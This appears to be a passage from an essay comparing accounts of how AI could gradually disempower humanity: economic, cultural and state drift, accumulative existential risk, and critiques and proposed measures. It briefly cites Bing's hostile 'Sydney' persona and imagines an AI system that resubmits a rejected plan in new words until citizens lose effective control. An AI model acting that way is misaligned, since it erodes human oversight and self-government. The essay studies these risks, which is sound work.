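In the economy, competition drives the change. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than one that trusts its software, and may lose customers. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people easier to replace before the AI is good enough to do their work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

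Culture drifts when AI systems write the stories, keep people company and choose what they see. An idea can then spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Nobody designed or asked for this character, but users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from the posts, and even models from other companies can now take it on after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm.

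A state drifts away from its citizens' interests when it no longer needs them. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. AI could give many governments similar income, along with police and soldiers that never refuse an order.

### One chain through all three

In an invented country, wages make up €60 of every €100 of income, and profits the other €40. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects €18 from wages and €8 from profits. Workers supply 69% of its revenue. Then AI replaces most of them, and wages fall to €10 while profits rise to €90. The government now collects €3 from wages and €18 from profits, so workers supply 14% of its revenue.

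The government uses some of the money to pay former workers an allowance. This keeps them out of poverty, but it makes them dependent on a state that used to need their money. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because an economic problem has become one more thing people have to trust the government to handle well.

The AI companies then ask parliament to repeal a law that requires a person to review important automated decisions. They can afford lobbyists, and they own the services most people use to get news and talk to their AI companions. Many voters have grown fond of these companions and see the law as an attack on them. Parliament repeals the law, companies dismiss the reviewers, and the share of income that goes to wages falls again.

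In this story, the companies cut their costs, ministers protect their revenue, and voters defend something they like, and none of them has to lie or break the law.

The three institutions can restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence passing between them can also do harm. Their example is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. Governments did eventually restrict smoking, which gives some hope, but they did so in societies that still needed healthy workers and whose voters had other sources of power.

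*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. In the invented country, it started with lost jobs. If it can start in culture, the economy or the state, protecting only one of them will not be enough.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way AI could slowly lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. On the "decisive" view, the catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over. On the "accumulative" view, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

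Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

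The society Kasirzadeh describes visibly breaks down, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues fear could have falling crime and excellent public services, so she can more easily say what to watch for. She wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI.

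She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic shows only that a crisis can spread everywhere, not that the damage would be permanent. Her distinction is useful even if that part of the argument is weak. Vredenburgh uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to criticise a model of how humanity might survive AI, because the model leaves out the slow routes to catastrophe.

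### Proposals, and the lesson of the oil states

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They start with ways to measure it. Statisticians could track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

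They also suggest limits, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and restrictions on what AI systems may own. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more reason companies have to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind countries that don't.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures and "AI delegates" that argue for a person's interests. It calls for research on ecosystem alignment, which means keeping a whole society of people and machines serving human interests.

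*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. As evidence, it claims that most people in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share some of the oil money through public jobs and subsidies. Both countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government.

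Norway is a harder case for the theory because it has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Its example supports acting early, while people still have influence to protect.

### Competition or ideology

Sadin also describes a change that people accept because each step is convenient. But he attributes it to an ideology, whereas the explanation given by Kulveit and colleagues requires only competition.

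If Sadin is right, a great deal should change if his readers took over every large technology company, because the new directors would not regard human beings as deficient. But on the competitive account, a director who brought back human reviewers would lose business to the first rival who did not.

Competition explains better than Sadin does why the process would continue even if nobody believed in it. It also explains why those who left his coalition of four parties would soon be replaced, which he does not. But beliefs affect competition, because a company that expects its rivals to hold back has less reason to rush. Sadin explains better why hardly anyone expects rivals to hold back. Officials who believe that adaptation is inevitable will not try to negotiate a common limit.

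### Influence or judgment

The two accounts also differ about what people lose. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people will lose influence, even if they still use their own judgment. An example would be a woman who reads every party's programme before she votes, in a state that no longer needs anything from its citizens and ignores them. Sadin worries mainly that people will stop using their judgment, such as a man who lets a chatbot choose his vote in a country where votes still decide everything.

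*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished: AI systems may exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. One man using a chatbot suffers none of these. But if nearly everyone voted as he does, AI would be deciding the country's future, and both accounts would apply.

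### Would good outcomes be enough?

For Sadin, good outcomes would not be enough, since his objection applies even to systems that work perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues are less definite. They call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, which suggests that good outcomes might be enough. Yet they say it would be an enormous loss of human potential if people no longer directed the economy, even a prosperous one. They also say that a culture made mostly by AI is not obviously bad in itself.

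The most consistent reading is that they value influence largely as insurance. People who are well off but powerless can't put things right if they stop being well off. Someone who cares only about results can accept this argument, but not Sadin's.

The insurance matters so much because Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent and could even end in human extinction. Sadin makes no such prediction. His "anhumanity" is an age in which people intervene less and less, and in the Libération interview he foresees hordes of people who have lost the power of speech living on in a dismal, uniform world.

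Sadin was once confident that the process would reverse. In a passage that Sutherland quotes from the 2018 book, he wrote that no movement that scorns human freedom has ever continued indefinitely without meeting resistance. Kulveit and colleagues have a strong answer, which is that past tyrannies depended on clerks and soldiers who could desert them, while a state run by machines would not. The historical record is therefore poor evidence about such a state, which is the case Sadin most needs it for.

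### Refusal and bargaining power

Sadin's main remedy is refusal, but competition makes it difficult. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people with AI will eventually lose out to those who do not.

Refusal is effective when the other side needs the person who refuses. Train drivers can stop the trains by striking, but if the trains can run without them, a strike just saves the company their wages. This loss of leverage is a better reason for urgency than Sadin's warning that people have two or three years left. If the theory is right, workers should ask for rules while employers still need their labor.

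The two sides disagree most about AI delegates. A tenant could have one negotiate with her landlord's software, and Kulveit and colleagues think this might preserve her influence in a world that moves too fast for her to follow. Sadin would see another machine speaking in a person's place, and in his view she could be worse off even if she paid less rent.

### Citizens who always say yes

Another imaginary country makes the difference between the accounts clear. Its citizens vote on every law and budget. An AI system drafts and explains each proposal, and the citizens have approved the last 400. The ballots are secret, the courts are independent, and nobody suffers for voting no.

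The example of the town council that always followed a perfect adviser was about whether accuracy is enough. In this case, nobody knows whether the system is accurate, and we are asking whether these voters still govern.

Sadin would say that the citizens have given up politics, but whether they have depends on how they vote. A citizen who studied all 400 proposals and agreed with each one still exercised her judgment every time. His complaint is justified if most people approved the proposals without reading them, even if every proposal was excellent.

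Kulveit and colleagues would need to know what happens when the citizens say no. Suppose they reject proposal 401, a plan to divert a river to cool a data centre. If the river stays where it is and officials draft another plan, then the citizens had power all along and seldom used it.

In another version, the system submits the same plan in different words. No official knows how to write an alternative, the hospitals already depend on the data centre, and the government does not need the voters' taxes or labour. The citizens can keep rejecting the plan, but the river will eventually be moved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this possibility, in which people keep their formal authority but lose effective influence. It counts the disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost any realistic way to regain that influence.

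The loss Sadin describes can lead to the one that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If nobody has drafted a budget for twenty years, voting one down may achieve nothing because nobody can write another.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, imagines an ending much like the second version, in which representatives ratify recommendations from systems they cannot understand. Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even though people may decide them less well, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. Sadin could accept this proposal almost unchanged.

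Nobody could distinguish the two versions by the voting record alone. The country could find out by drafting and carrying out a few real decisions without the system each year, as a hospital tests its emergency generator. The test would probably make some of those decisions worse.

A subtler possibility is that citizens can still vote no and have it count, but the system has shaped what they want through their news and companions. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary life, because people have always learned what to want from their culture.

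### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out society's response. He focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, and finds both accounts technologically deterministic, meaning that technology develops and society is merely affected by it. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, that the citizens they describe are mostly passive, and that both accounts assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

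His alternative starts from how people interpret events. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whatever the state of its accounts. Fear of AI could likewise alter the course of AI before AI itself has changed much. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and groups that have lost work or autonomy because of it.

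He also expects the shock to affect countries differently. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, may absorb it better than the United States. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology exists, and might prevent it from being built.

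He is right that both papers say little about organised opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why opposition would weaken, and his examples don't refute it. The Luddites lost, and the Hollywood writers had bargaining power because studios needed their scripts. His examples show that people resist, but not that they would win once nobody needed their work.

The two positions may describe different periods. People have bargaining power as long as the economy needs them, so the conflicts Jedlička predicts are most likely to succeed early on. He concedes that governments could suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and their warning would have served its purpose if it provoked enough opposition to prevent the outcome.

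On differences between countries, they can answer that a state that holds back will fall behind economically and militarily. This is plausible for weapons and factories but less convincing for courts and schools, since a country that keeps human judges would not obviously grow more slowly.

Several of these criticisms also apply to Sadin. His nightingales give up singing almost without an argument, and his claim that every country merely adds a "local tonality" to the Californian model leaves little room for differences between institutions. The four-party coalition he describes has no organised opponent, although he organised a counter-summit himself. But interpretation matters more in his account than in the gradual scenarios, because aletheic power depends on it.

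### Could aligned AI defend its users?

Another objection is that AI that is faithful to its users could protect them. It could explain a new law to a voter, warn her that a convenient service is reducing her influence, and help her organise with others. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, adds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the gains from automation, and researchers are at least learning how to align AI systems.

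Kulveit and colleagues reply that every system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts. Suppose ten firms each have a perfectly faithful AI adviser. A firm that replaces its staff saves €1 million, but its former workers then buy less, which costs each of the ten firms €200,000 in sales. Replacing its staff therefore gains a firm €800,000 whatever the others do, and every adviser correctly recommends it. When all ten follow the advice, each saves €1 million, loses €2 million in sales and ends up €1 million worse off.

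Each firm is already getting the right advice, so better advice would not help. An enforceable agreement among all ten firms would help, and AI advisers might make one easier to negotiate. So the objection has some force, but only if the advisers can help create rules that bind everyone.

Faithful advisers also don't make their users equal. A tenant's AI may argue her case well, but it cannot give her another flat to move to. Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough to preserve people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example of the citizens who approved 400 proposals shows that people can also lose influence while keeping the vote.

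None of this affects Sadin much, since a perfectly loyal assistant would give people even more reason to stop deciding for themselves.

### Attempts to model and measure it in 2026

Sahoo simulated how quickly institutions might lose the human capacity to govern. Without countermeasures, the simulated institutions reached a point of no return in 15 to 20 years. With commonly proposed measures, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, they reached it in 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on the rates of decline built into the simulation, so they are more an illustration of the argument than a forecast.

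*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skill that worries Sadin. It assumes that people need some ability in order to learn, that learning takes practice, and that people forget what they don't use. Under these assumptions, skills hold up until AI reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapse into a dependence that is hard to reverse. Its supporting evidence includes the fall in detection among colonoscopy doctors, but the Norwegian trial did not find that fall. If such a threshold exists, steady results below it would give no warning of the collapse.

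Work on measuring this loss of influence is at an earlier stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence from 0 to 1 but does not specify how that influence is distributed among people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests tracking institutions over time to detect it before its worst effects occur.

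Sharma and colleagues, who looked for disempowerment in conversations with Claude, suggest how individual and social losses of influence could be connected. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If such teams win while their human members act on values that are not really their own, important work could drift away from human values even though people still hold the jobs. Nobody has measured whether this is happening, but if it is, the harm to individuals that Sadin complains about would also affect the economy.

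### Two literatures with few connections

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Sadin, Ellul or Stiegler. Kasirzadeh cites Zuboff and the philosopher Byung-Chul Han on surveillance, but not Sadin. Jedlička does not discuss Sadin either, but he connects indirectly to the French tradition by citing Langdon Winner's work on autonomous technology, which drew heavily on Ellul. Sutherland discusses Sadin without referring to researchers on AI risk. Pizarro Contreras, who compared Sadin with Bostrom in 2021, is an exception.
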